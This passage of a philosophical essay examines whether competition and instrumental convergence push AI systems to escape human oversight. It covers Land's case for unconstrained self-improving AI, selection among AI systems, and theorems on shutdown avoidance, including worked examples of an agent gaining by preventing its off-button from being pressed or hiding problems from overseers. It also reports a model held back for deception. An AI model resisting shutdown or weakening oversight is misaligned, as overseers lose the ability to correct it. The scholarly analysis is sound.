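Training a model to be more capable can also make it less safe. Huang and colleagues found that teaching their model to reason had raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can improve reasoning without this loss of safety. This is further evidence that the size of the trade-off between safety and capability depends on the training method.

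### Can the cost be negative?

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop, so the tax cannot be negative even if a model improves. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a negative tax is worth taking seriously as a possibility, because some methods for making AI systems safer also make them more capable.

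The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The method makes models less toxic and much more useful. The essay describes GPT-4 as "far more useful and far more aligned" than the raw model. Every leading laboratory adopted the method, probably more for commercial reasons than out of concern about catastrophe. The essay also quotes a 2022 paper from Anthropic, in which this kind of training improved large models, while those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters performed worse. The later results on reasoning models don't fit that pattern neatly, since a 32-billion-parameter model lost half its score and a 4-billion-parameter model gained.

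This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the system already has the right objective and scores every option correctly. Suppose the system running the machine underestimates wear and calculates its score as 28x − x². It would choose 14 hours, for a true score of 84. If a person who knows the machine limits it to 12 hours, the score the system expects falls from 196 to 192, but the true score rises from 84 to 96.

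The person could have done even better by explaining how fast the machine wears out. The system would then have chosen 10 hours and scored 100 without any limit. The constraint helped because it carried information, and the information would have helped more on its own. Human feedback also gives a language model information. A raw model continues text, and feedback teaches it that the task is to answer the question.

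One commenter on the essay makes essentially this objection. The commenter expects that the model would become even more capable if the people giving feedback rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, because refusing some requests limits what it can do. The essay's defenders reply that feedback changes a model's behaviour far more than refusals do, and that its usefulness is part of how the method works. Both sides can be right, because they compare the trained model with different things. A model trained on human feedback is more capable than a raw model (a negative tax), but probably less capable than a model that learned just as much about its task and has no restrictions (a positive tax).

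Premise 2 depends on the second comparison, because a builder who wants a capable system will use human feedback anyway and only has to decide whether to add restrictions. Another commenter points out that safety work could improve AI on average while the easiest dangerous system remained easier to build than the easiest safe one. A negative tax in the essay's sense would not close that gap.

The essay's case is stronger for human involvement in general, much of which supplies information. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time, and to get approval or confirmation only 11 percent of the time. When people interrupted it, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Users also reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single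 action. Someone who rejects a plan may be telling the agent what the task is, so removing people from that stage could easily make the agent worse at its job.

A constraint can also make up for the options it removes if people trust the restricted system with more, because that trust improves its remaining options. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that a restriction does not change how good the remaining options are.

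Premise 2 is therefore true in a narrower form than its wording suggests. With a fixed objective and everything else equal, a constraint never raises the best achievable score, but how much it lowers that score, if at all, has to be measured. The measurements so far come from systems that still have a lot to learn from people. A more capable system might need less information from people, and would lose a larger share of its time to each approval. Both changes would increase the performance lost to constraints, though better training methods have so far reduced it. Whether rivals could exploit the remaining loss is a separate question.

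## Whether competition favours unconstrained systems

A constraint that lowers a system's performance by a few percent may not bother its owner, but according to premise 3 it still matters, because rivals who don't adopt it will gain ground. Nick Land holds the most extreme version of this view, that competition works against every goal except intelligence itself. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona thinks Land's ideas matter more now because Land has long believed that "capitalism is AI". Land made his arguments about machine goals mostly in short blog posts in the 2010s.

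### Land's argument

Land begins by claiming that Omohundro's basic drives, such as self-preservation, efficiency and creativity, are the only real ends. In a passage of *Against Orthogonality* that Pollack quotes, he argues that nature has never produced a final value except through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that every end began as a means that grew out of proportion. Love of one's children, for example, helped genes to spread before anyone valued it for its own sake. Pollack thinks this may be true, at least if nature is all there is.

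It doesn't follow that the drives are the only real ends, because a means that has become an end is a real end too. People who use contraception still want sex, even though they are preventing the reproduction that explains why they want it.

In the second step of his argument, Land ranks the growth of intelligence as the highest drive, because intelligence helps with everything else a system does. He concludes that constrained systems will eventually lose to systems that use their intelligence to improve themselves, because any goal fixed from outside, whether paperclips or human welfare, diverts effort from self-improvement.

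Compound growth makes this step persuasive. Suppose one system puts all its gains into improving itself and doubles its resources every year. A rival that starts at the same size uses a tenth of each year's gains to make paperclips, so its resources grow by a factor of 1.9 each year. The rival still has 37 percent of their combined resources after ten years, but only about 0.6 percent after 100.

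But the rival could improve itself first and pursue its goal later. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over the whole future has good reason to do this, and while it waits, it grows exactly as fast as the pure self-improver. This kind of competition puts impatient systems at a disadvantage, but a patient system can keep almost any goal. A machine built to promote human welfare can delay less, because people need to eat in the meantime.

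Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often argue that an agent will protect its goals from change. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he opposes killing now and can foresee what he would do. In *Will-to-Think*, Land replaces this with a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't work out how in advance, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning. Land calls the desire to take it the will to think. He thinks it is self-contradictory to argue that people have a better guide to action than intelligence, since making the argument relies on thought. He also thinks that those who refuse the pill will lose to those who take it.

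The revised example is more realistic than the original, because learning changes people in ways they could not have foreseen. But Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way of becoming more intelligent that put his values at less risk, or study ethics before he decided. He could also think hard about the pill and conclude that its unknown effects on his conscience make it too risky. Using thought to reach a decision doesn't commit him to wanting as much of it as possible, whatever else he might lose.

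In the post *Pythia Unbound*, Land takes up a scenario about an AI that earns a button press for each question it answers correctly, and he sides with the AI. The AI gives helpful answers until people depend on it. When they ask it to cure a rare disease, it supplies the genetic template for a virus that is really a tiny machine under its control. It then converts the Earth into equipment for pressing the button and guarding it from every threat. Land urges the AI to forget the button and instead improve its own intelligence and turn the solar system into computing machinery.

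The machine in the story has no reason to take Land's advice. It cares only about the button, and would use extra intelligence to guard the button better. Land needs some force that would make the machine drop this goal. His main candidate is competition, but a machine that has already conquered the Earth no longer faces any.

### The price of a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's case more cautiously. It concedes that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. It also accepts that a crude optimiser with access to money, automated laboratories and hacking tools could do enormous damage, and says that most of the near-term danger probably comes from such systems. But it denies that a reflective, self-improving system would keep a crude goal it had picked up in training.

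According to the essay, keeping a fixed goal takes work, so in a ruthless enough race a system that has to do this work may lose to one that doesn't. A machine devoted to paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip", a human idea about bent wire, into whatever physics it comes to believe. It has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after it discovers that the goal was an accident of training. It also has to refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while holding off rivals that pursue general capability directly.

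The essay does not estimate the size of the burden, which could be tiny. A machine able to run a solar system could probably keep track of what a paperclip is with a minute share of its computing power, and it could leave the hard cases until it was ready to manufacture. The goal of increasing intelligence needs translation too, because "intelligence" is at least as vague as "paperclip". A machine that kept rebuilding its own mind would have to decide each time which changes counted as improvements. Bostrom already accepts that some goals would not last in minds that can modify themselves, so the disagreement is about how many goals competition would remove.

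The essay's best evidence is human history. Evolution gave people a desire for status and an urge to explore nearby land, and these led to rockets, Antarctic expeditions and very abstract mathematics. This is some evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows, although it comes from one species. It is weaker evidence that goals converge on intelligence, because people have kept their appetites, as the essay acknowledges, and few value intelligence above everything else.

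To its credit, the essay lists five findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changes radically.
- Self-modifying systems protect the goals they inherited and do not drift towards expanding their options.
- Systems with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat systems that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.
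- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
- One system locks in a crude goal before selection has time to act.

Researchers could look for the first four in experiments, though they would have to define "narrow goal" and "radical change of understanding". One sympathetic commenter struggled to make the essay's claim concrete enough to bet on. By the time anyone observed the fifth, it would be too late to do much with the knowledge.

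### Agents, tools and natural selection

The writer Gwern Branwen made a more practical argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI, in Gwern's sense, only supplies information and leaves every action to a person, whereas an agent AI acts for itself. Some people had hoped that tools would provide the benefits of advanced AI without the danger. Gwern gave two reasons to expect agents to outcompete them.

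One argument is that agents are better than tools at acting. A program that recommends trades for a person to approve will lose to a program that trades in milliseconds. A second argument is that agents are better at learning and thinking. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database, and these choices draw on the same skill as choosing actions in the world. A company that sold only tools would then have slower and less intelligent products.

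Gwern's prediction has largely held, since the leading companies now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them.

Tools may still be used alongside agents. Much of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict text, which requires no action in the world, so an agent might rely on a large predictive model for most of its knowledge. If Gwern's argument is right, companies will face commercial pressure to remove oversight that slows routine work, such as waiting for approval on every task. They will have much less reason to remove controls that people use only in emergencies, such as an off switch, because these take no time unless someone uses them.

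RAND, a research organisation, models the economic effects of two extremes. In its Tool World, AI only assists people. In its Agent World, AI agents perform tasks at least as well as people and can also replicate themselves, which makes them more comparable to biological organisms.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed that comparison in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because many developers build them, new versions draw heavily on old ones, and customers abandon the versions that serve them worse. He expects this process to favour systems that seek power and that deceive people when deception helps them. This can happen even if nobody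 wants it, because a company that hesitates to hand over decisions to AI may lose business to one that doesn't.

Hendrycks does not regard the outcome as fixed. He recommends careful design of the systems' motives, limits on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, helps to explain how such measures could work:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

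Here z measures a trait, such as how constrained a system is, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average difference in z between a system and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

Suppose half of all systems are constrained (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0), and that constrained systems leave 0.9 copies for every copy the others leave. Selection alone would reduce the constrained share from 50 percent to 47.4 percent in one generation. If developers then added constraints to a tenth of the unconstrained systems' copies, the share would rise to 52.6 percent. The second term could be large for AI because developers change their systems deliberately in every generation, unlike natural mutations, which are random. However, developers could also remove constraints.

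### Ants and early winners

Selection doesn't always favour intelligence. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, even though they evolve slowly. Small AI agents could copy themselves using very few resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors, so a huge number of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few highly intelligent ones.

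The essay's author replies that ants are not competing with people to rule the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. The first point is correct, but it narrows the claim to contests for control of everything. Intelligence may win those, while simple organisms do well in most other contests. The second point is overstated. The United States began a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants in 1957, but the ants spread anyway.

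Selection also requires rivals, so one early winner could end it. A system with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, might gain a decisive lead and then prevent any competitor from arising. The essay calls this the real crux. It answers that staying in power would take a great deal of intelligence, because the winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That is probably true, but the winner could do all this as a means to making paperclips. With no rivals left, it could also spend resources on paperclips without losing out to a competitor. Whatever goal the winner happened to have would last. By the same reasoning, an early winner that cared about people could continue to do so without being outcompeted.

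### Who does the selecting

Selection among AI systems currently has limited variation to act on, because a small number of companies build the most capable models by broadly similar methods. People also decide which models get computing power and are allowed to operate, so the process is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. Dogs outnumber wolves by thousands to one, largely because they suit people better.

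The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, whose early work drew on Land, makes a related point in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He argues that Land treats the market as a law of nature, although people made the environment in which selection happens and can remake it. He also accuses Land of a faulty inference, because even if winners are intelligent, that would not show that the contest rewarded intelligence. A trait can be common among winners without having helped them win.

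Developers can select only for what they can observe. A company that tests its models before release favours models that pass, but a model could pass because it is safe or because it recognises the test. Still, tests do sometimes stop a release. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

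OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. It also says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition always forces developers to drop constraints, since OpenAI had several strong rivals and still held back a model because of its behaviour.

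The delays were short, though. The pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. These delays don't show what a company would do if safety required a delay of several years, or if a rival were about to overtake it permanently. OpenAI also set its own standards. A company can still use an unreleased model internally, although OpenAI now requires a review before internal use too.

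Competition also pushes the other way. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision to replace most of Claude Code's approval requests with a faster automatic check. A rival that still made its users approve every command would be slower and so at a disadvantage. This pressure, which Gwern predicted, removed people from many small decisions, but it did not remove the constraint, as the automatic check happened to be stricter than the approval requests it replaced. Faster supervision may not be stricter for decisions that are harder to check automatically.

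### Winning and deserving to win

Even if Land were right about which systems will win, it would not follow that they ought to win. Bindweed outcompetes tomatoes in a neglected garden, but that gives a gardener no reason to prefer it. As Negarestani puts it in the Triple Ampersand essay, saying that a system outcompetes others describes the result of selection but does not justify it.

Land is inconsistent about whether he is making a moral claim. In the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê remarked that people always ask whether Land is for the process he describes, and that this isn't really the point. Land agreed. But he plainly takes a side in *Pythia Unbound*, and *Will-to-Think* argues for it. Land's argument is that whatever people want, a superior mind would be better at solving the problems in the way. The way to get any of it is therefore through Pythia, his name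 for such a mind, and he concludes that "what we really want, is Pythia".

Negarestani answers that needing something as a means does not make it the goal, just as a writer needs oxygen but wants to write. Also, a superior mind would help people get what they want only if it were willing to, and Land wants it free of any obligation to do so. If Pythia is free to ignore human wishes, it may not be a means of fulfilling them at all.

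In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) defends Land against Negarestani's earlier work and concludes that Land can answer every objection in it. According to Negarestani, Le's defence replaces discussion with demonstration, since it holds that only time will tell who was right and that superior intelligences will filter out mistaken human ideals better than argument could. Perhaps they would, but the surviving ideals would be those hardest to eliminate, and anyone who called them better would need some standard other than survival.

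An outcome isn't good just because it is inevitable. Everyone dies eventually, and doctors still have good reason to postpone death. If nothing could stop unconstrained systems from taking over, people might have no duty to stop them, but the result could still be terrible.

Land's "ought" therefore seems to depend on the premise that intelligence is the highest value. Some people are attracted to a similar view. *Paperclips can't fight back* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects "dumb" matter everywhere to turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" and calls this the ultimate destiny of the universe. Someone who shares that hope can welcome Land's conclusion, but Land has not given other people a reason to share the hope. Even if we accept the premise, the system that wins a competition might not produce the most intelligence overall, since it could destroy many other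 minds on the way.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* relies on the milder premise that value might lie in richer thought, agency, understanding and beauty, and that human brains might not be the only things that can produce them. On this view, a future in which humans were no longer central could still be good. That may be right, and it usefully corrects the assumption that only a human future could matter. But the essay's selection argument supports only the conclusion that the winners would be intelligent and good at keeping their options open. It gives no reason to expect them to make anything beautiful, or to have experiences at all.

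Negarestani himself thinks that some machines could deserve freedom, but on different grounds. He holds that being human, in the sense that carries rights, means being able to take part in giving and judging reasons, which does not require a human body. If an AI could bind itself by shared norms, people would owe it recognition and would have no right to use it as a mere tool. A system that people could only fear or obey would have no comparable claim, however capable it was. Because a machine would earn its freedom by being answerable to others, his argument does not support freeing it from correction.

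## Why a goal-directed system may gain from weaker oversight

Competition can lead people to loosen their oversight of a system. According to premise 4, the system itself may also gain from weaker oversight, whatever its goal is. Clark quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the basic idea: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot chooses plans by how likely they are to end with coffee on the table, it will give a low score to any plan in which somebody switches it off before it finishes, even if it has no fear of death.

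### Useful for almost any goal

Omohundro expected capable goal-driven systems to improve themselves, keep their goals from changing, protect themselves and acquire resources, even if nobody designed them to. He called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's similar list adds better technology. He calls the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that the same means are useful for many different goals.

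Self-preservation and keeping the present goal matter most for oversight, because an override can stop a system or redirect it.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that survival, resources and so on would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that capable agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some items on the list but denies that the second follows from it. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their projects, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way, because that would delay the milk.

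A system that would be better off without oversight may still not try to escape it, because the gain may not justify the effort.

### What an override costs the system

Clark expresses the benefit of escaping oversight as a subtraction:

expected attainment = X* − d, where d = v × L

X* is how much of its goal the system expects to achieve if nobody ever overrides it, v is the chance of an override, and L is the average loss if one happens. The expected loss from overrides is d = vL. If X* is 100, v is 5 percent and L is 80, then d = 0.05 × 80 = 4, and the system expects to achieve 96.

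The calculation is the same whether the system is making paperclips or proving theorems. It requires only that the goal takes time and that the system must keep running, with its goal unchanged, until the work is done. Clark excludes goals that a system could achieve at once or hand over to a process that can continue without it.

If v rises and L stays the same, the system achieves less on average. But L may fall as v rises. Suppose people become twice as likely to step in, mostly to make small corrections, so that v rises to 10 percent and L, the average loss, falls to 30. Then d falls from 4 to 3, and the system achieves more on average even though people interrupt it twice as often.

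Overseers also catch mistakes, though the example so far has treated every override as a pure loss. Suppose the system's own errors would lower its score by 6 points on average, and that overseers would catch every error. The system would then score 94 alone and 96 with oversight, so it would gain from keeping its overseers.

| Average cost of the system's own errors | Score without oversight | Score with oversight |
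|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 97 | 96 |
| 6 | 94 | 96 |

In this example, oversight is worth having if the errors it prevents would cause losses of more than 4. This can be true even if the system has no doubts about its goal, as long as it makes mistakes that people notice in time.

This is why Clark limits the claim to settled systems, which expect overrides neither to give them useful information nor to prevent errors. A settled system can be wrong, because the condition is about what it believes. For example, a system that believes it makes no errors might expect to score 100 without oversight and 96 with it. It would then prefer to have no oversight, but its errors would lose it 6 points and it would score 94. Clark describes this as a failure of overconfidence, and it is a failure by the standard of the system's own goal.

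Greater capability has two opposite effects on this calculation. A more competent system makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to gain from people who would catch them. Halving the loss from its errors would move a system from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, where oversight is a net loss. However, people also have less reason to override a system that works well. If v falls along with the errors, the system also loses less by keeping overseers.

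Even a settled system will act on its incentive only if some available action gains it more than it gives up. In the example, making an override less likely could gain it at most 4 points, so it would not give up 5 to do so. Clark calls the discount "a regret, not a plan" when no available action would bring a net gain.

Clark concedes that the claim is close to true by definition when all these conditions hold. A system that expects only losses from overrides expects to do better with fewer of them. The claim is therefore hard to refute, but it leaves open how many real systems meet the conditions.

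Clark also tested whether current AI models could work out this argument for themselves. Eight models from different developers received the premises in abstract form: a settled goal, a need for continued operation, a standing human power to override, and no corrective value in using that power. Of 79 answers, 76 concluded that the possibility of an override lowers the system's expected success, and 60 concluded that the system has reason to make overrides less likely or less damaging. In a pilot, the instructions said that the override was outside the system's control, and three of the eight models reasonably declined to conclude that the system had any such reason. The experiment shows that models can follow the argument when given the premises, but not that they believe the premises are true of themselves or would act on the conclusion.

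### Counting all possible goals

Clark's formula applies to one goal at a time. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* examines what share of all possible goals would give a system reason to avoid shutdown, using a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model contains a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function gives every state a number, its reward, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

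Suppose an agent can reach any of four end states with equal ease and will stay permanently in the one it chooses. One of these states is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the states. In six of them, shutdown has the highest reward, so the agent chooses it. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent chooses another state.

In this example, shutdown has the same average reward as each of the other end states. The agent still usually avoids it because it is only one of four options. With 99 other end states, the agent would avoid shutdown under 99 percent of the reward assignments.

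The general result covers far more complicated environments but is less precise. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. For any given end state, at least as many of all the possible rearrangements make it best to end up elsewhere as make it best to end up there. An agent can't leave shutdown, so an agent that does best elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. The paper illustrates this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost will kill the player at once for going left, most reward functions make it better to go another way, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

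The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent's behaviour is exactly optimal. The part about shutdown counts only the average reward over an endless future, so a reward collected briefly along the way makes no difference. The paper acknowledges that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments. Clark adds that the paper's lead author, Alexander Turner, has argued that trained systems do not optimise their reward.

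The theorem also counts all rearrangements equally. As the paper notes, this is a poor guide to what developers will build, because they try to specify good rewards. Equal counting also makes the share depend on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose one of the three alternatives to shutdown is "resting in the kitchen", and a modeller replaces it with ten different spots in the kitchen. Shutdown is now one of 13 end states, and the share of assignments that favour avoiding it rises from 75 to 92 percent, even though the robot and the kitchen haven't changed. We therefore shouldn't treat 75 percent as the probability that a real system would resist.

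### Options are not the same as survival

Gallow asks a similar question without a fixed list of end states. He imagines a superintelligent agent with desires chosen at random from all possible desires, including desires about which actions it takes and how the whole future goes. For any two actions, this agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If it faces a single, final choice between only two options, accepting shutdown or resisting it, random desires give us no reason to expect resistance.

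A bias appears when some choices lead to further choices. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are four prizes, and the agent is equally likely to want each of them most, it has a three-quarters chance of waiting on the first day. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with four end states, so Gallow does not dispute that random goals tend to favour keeping options open.

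He disputes that keeping options open amounts to staying alive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which guarantees its survival but ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing leads to more possible futures and it has no particular reason to count death among the worse ones.

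Gallow finds some support for the idea that agents protect their goals. In a simple case, an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires leaves two futures open, and changing them leaves one. If each of the three futures is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a two-in-three chance of keeping its desires. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change what it wants. But he finds no general bias towards self-preservation, gathering resources, or improving technology or intelligence, so he concludes that the thesis is mostly false.

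*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects even the claim about protecting goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what rationality demands, but it is less reassuring about a machine that chooses plans by how well they serve its present goal. Like Gandhi when he is offered the pill, the machine still has that goal when it decides.

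Gallow's argument succeeds against the claim that most possible goals favour survival. But it doesn't refute Clark's claim, which assumes a goal that requires the system to keep running. A system with such a goal achieves less if it is shut down early, however rare such goals are among all possible ones. They are probably common among the goals developers try to give their systems, because most useful work takes time. Gallow himself assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task.

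### Goals that fit the training

Perhaps, then, we should count only the goals that a system could plausibly have learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals that would have produced the best possible behaviour during training. Their example is *CoinRun*, a video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that, during training, was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted this training equally well, and when researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

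Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else, and where none of the states it can reach appeared in training. The agent's learned goal could assign any rewards to these states and still fit the training. Krakovna and Kramar prove their result by swapping rewards.

Suppose the learned goal gives 30 points for shutdown, which the agent can collect only once, and 2 points for each moment it spends in another state, where it can stay indefinitely. The agent values a reward 10 percent less for each moment it has to wait. Staying is therefore worth 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 20 points, and the agent prefers to shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 300 points and shutdown is worth 2, so the agent avoids shutdown. The agent never reached either state in training, so the swapped goal fits its training just as well as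 the original.

If the agent can reach n states of this kind, every goal that favours shutdown can be matched with n different goals that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is again three quarters when n = 3. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, more states qualify and the share rises.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

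- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects this goal at random from all the goals that fit.
- The agent has a finite number of states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- The new situation leads to no state that the agent visited in training.

Thorstad objects to the random selection. He imagines a person who comes across somebody's pet albino snake and could steal it. The person has probably never faced this decision, but has learned that stealing is wrong and will walk away. If learning worked as Krakovna and Kramar assume, experience with other people's goats and garden snakes would provide no guidance about an albino snake. Walking away would also become less likely with each extra option, such as using the snake to scare children. Thorstad argues that AI models, like people, learn general features of situations, such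 as what theft is, and use them to respond sensibly to new cases. A model that had learned to honour requests to stop could therefore do so in new situations too.

This objection rules out n/(n + 1) as an estimate of how trained systems will behave. *CoinRun* supports Thorstad on this point, because the agent learned a simple, recognisable goal, to run to the end of the level, and did not behave as if training had picked its goal at random from the huge number that fitted. But that goal was the wrong one, so learning general features doesn't guarantee learning the right ones. Krakovna and Kramar's result still shows that perfect behaviour in training is compatible with a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. Experiments are needed to find out how likely training is to produce such a goal. Thorstad agrees that developers could reasonably worry that current training includes too few requests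 to stop, and that adding more might make systems safer.

### A button and a request

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that doesn't depend on counting goals. In Thorstad's restatement, an agent has a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent expects an outcome worth 100 if nobody presses the button and 20 if somebody does.

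| Action | Chance that the button is pressed | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent pressing | 1% | 99.2 |
| Leave the button alone | 5% | 96 |
| Press the button | 100% | 20 |

The agent does best by preventing the button from being pressed. If it expected more from shutdown than from continuing, it would do best by pressing the button itself. Thornley's theorem shows that any agent that meets his conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and to cause it to be pressed if it prefers what will happen with the button pressed. This is a problem for designers who want an agent that leaves the button to them.

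The theorem has six conditions, most of which ask only for a modest kind of consistency:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It does not care if probability shifts between results to which it is indifferent.
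- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Clark also quotes a result of Thornley's in which agents will often interfere with the shutdown button even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. The more patient the agents are, the greater the loss they will accept. These results are stronger than the counting arguments in one respect, because they apply whatever the agent's goal is. They do not cover agents that have no preference between being shut down and continuing, and Thornley has proposed a design based on this exception.

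Thorstad accepts the first five conditions for the sake of argument, but objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but he drops it when Thorstad tells him to, because his preference changes once he has received the request. Thorstad gives two reasons why an artificial agent's preference might change too.

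An urgent request to stop can change what the agent believes, because the people making it may have noticed a danger that the agent missed. Suppose the agent in the table now thinks there is a 30 percent chance that continuing will lead to a disaster worth −300. Continuing is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = −20, which is worse than the 20 points it expects from shutdown.

An agent may also care about a request to stop in itself. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, it will not be indifferent between obeying the request and disabling the button after hearing it. It then fails Thornley's last condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

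The argument about beliefs is consistent with the theorem. Once the agent prefers shutdown, the theorem implies that it will try to get the button pressed. Thornley wants to avoid this too, because he is looking for an agent that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. Thorstad doesn't consider trying to cause shutdown a fault when the alternative is a catastrophe, and he is surely right.

Both of Thorstad's reasons depend on the agent's goal. A paperclip maximiser that receives an urgent request to stop might learn that its factory is about to explode, and so have good reason to listen. But if people want it to stop because it is poisoning a river, the only threat to paperclip production it learns of is that somebody may soon press its shutdown button, and it could try harder to prevent that. Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people would behave differently, but he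 argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that real systems will lack that concern. Thornley's argument that a fully aligned agent would be difficult to build doesn't show this, because an agent can often disobey people, as Thorstad's dog disobeys him, without being willing to kill them.

This is a fair demand, although comparing AI to a dog is generous to AI. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to be safe to live with, and have much less experience with AI.

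Thorstad's objection is also weaker before anyone has made a request. An agent that prefers to continue and expects to learn nothing useful from requests has a reason to prevent them, which it could do by hiding a problem that would alarm people. An agent that expects to learn from requests has the opposite incentive, which is why some researchers want systems to be uncertain about their own goals.

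### How much the incentive explains

Thorstad raises a broader problem for any argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and staying in operation could help with one while damaging another. Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 points for each parcel it delivers and loses 50 for ignoring a request to stop. If it has only three parcels left, it should stop, because delivering them would earn only 30 points. To predict what an agent will do, we have to know its goals and how much weight each one has. If its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, continuing would also damage many of the goals people might plausibly have given it.

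This objection succeeds against anyone who argues directly from "survival helps with almost any goal" to "a capable AI would resist shutdown and destroy us", because that conclusion also requires the premise that the system places little or no weight on human welfare. The objection doesn't undermine Clark's claim, which is about the system's total score and applies only where an override would lower that total.

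Other philosophers have raised similar doubts about what follows from convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States also seek power, but a powerful state doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people in them. Sharadin (2024) considers two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal and concludes that neither supports the frightening conclusions people draw from convergence.

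*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, controlling a newspaper is more useful than controlling a laboratory for winning an election, but less useful for curing a disease.

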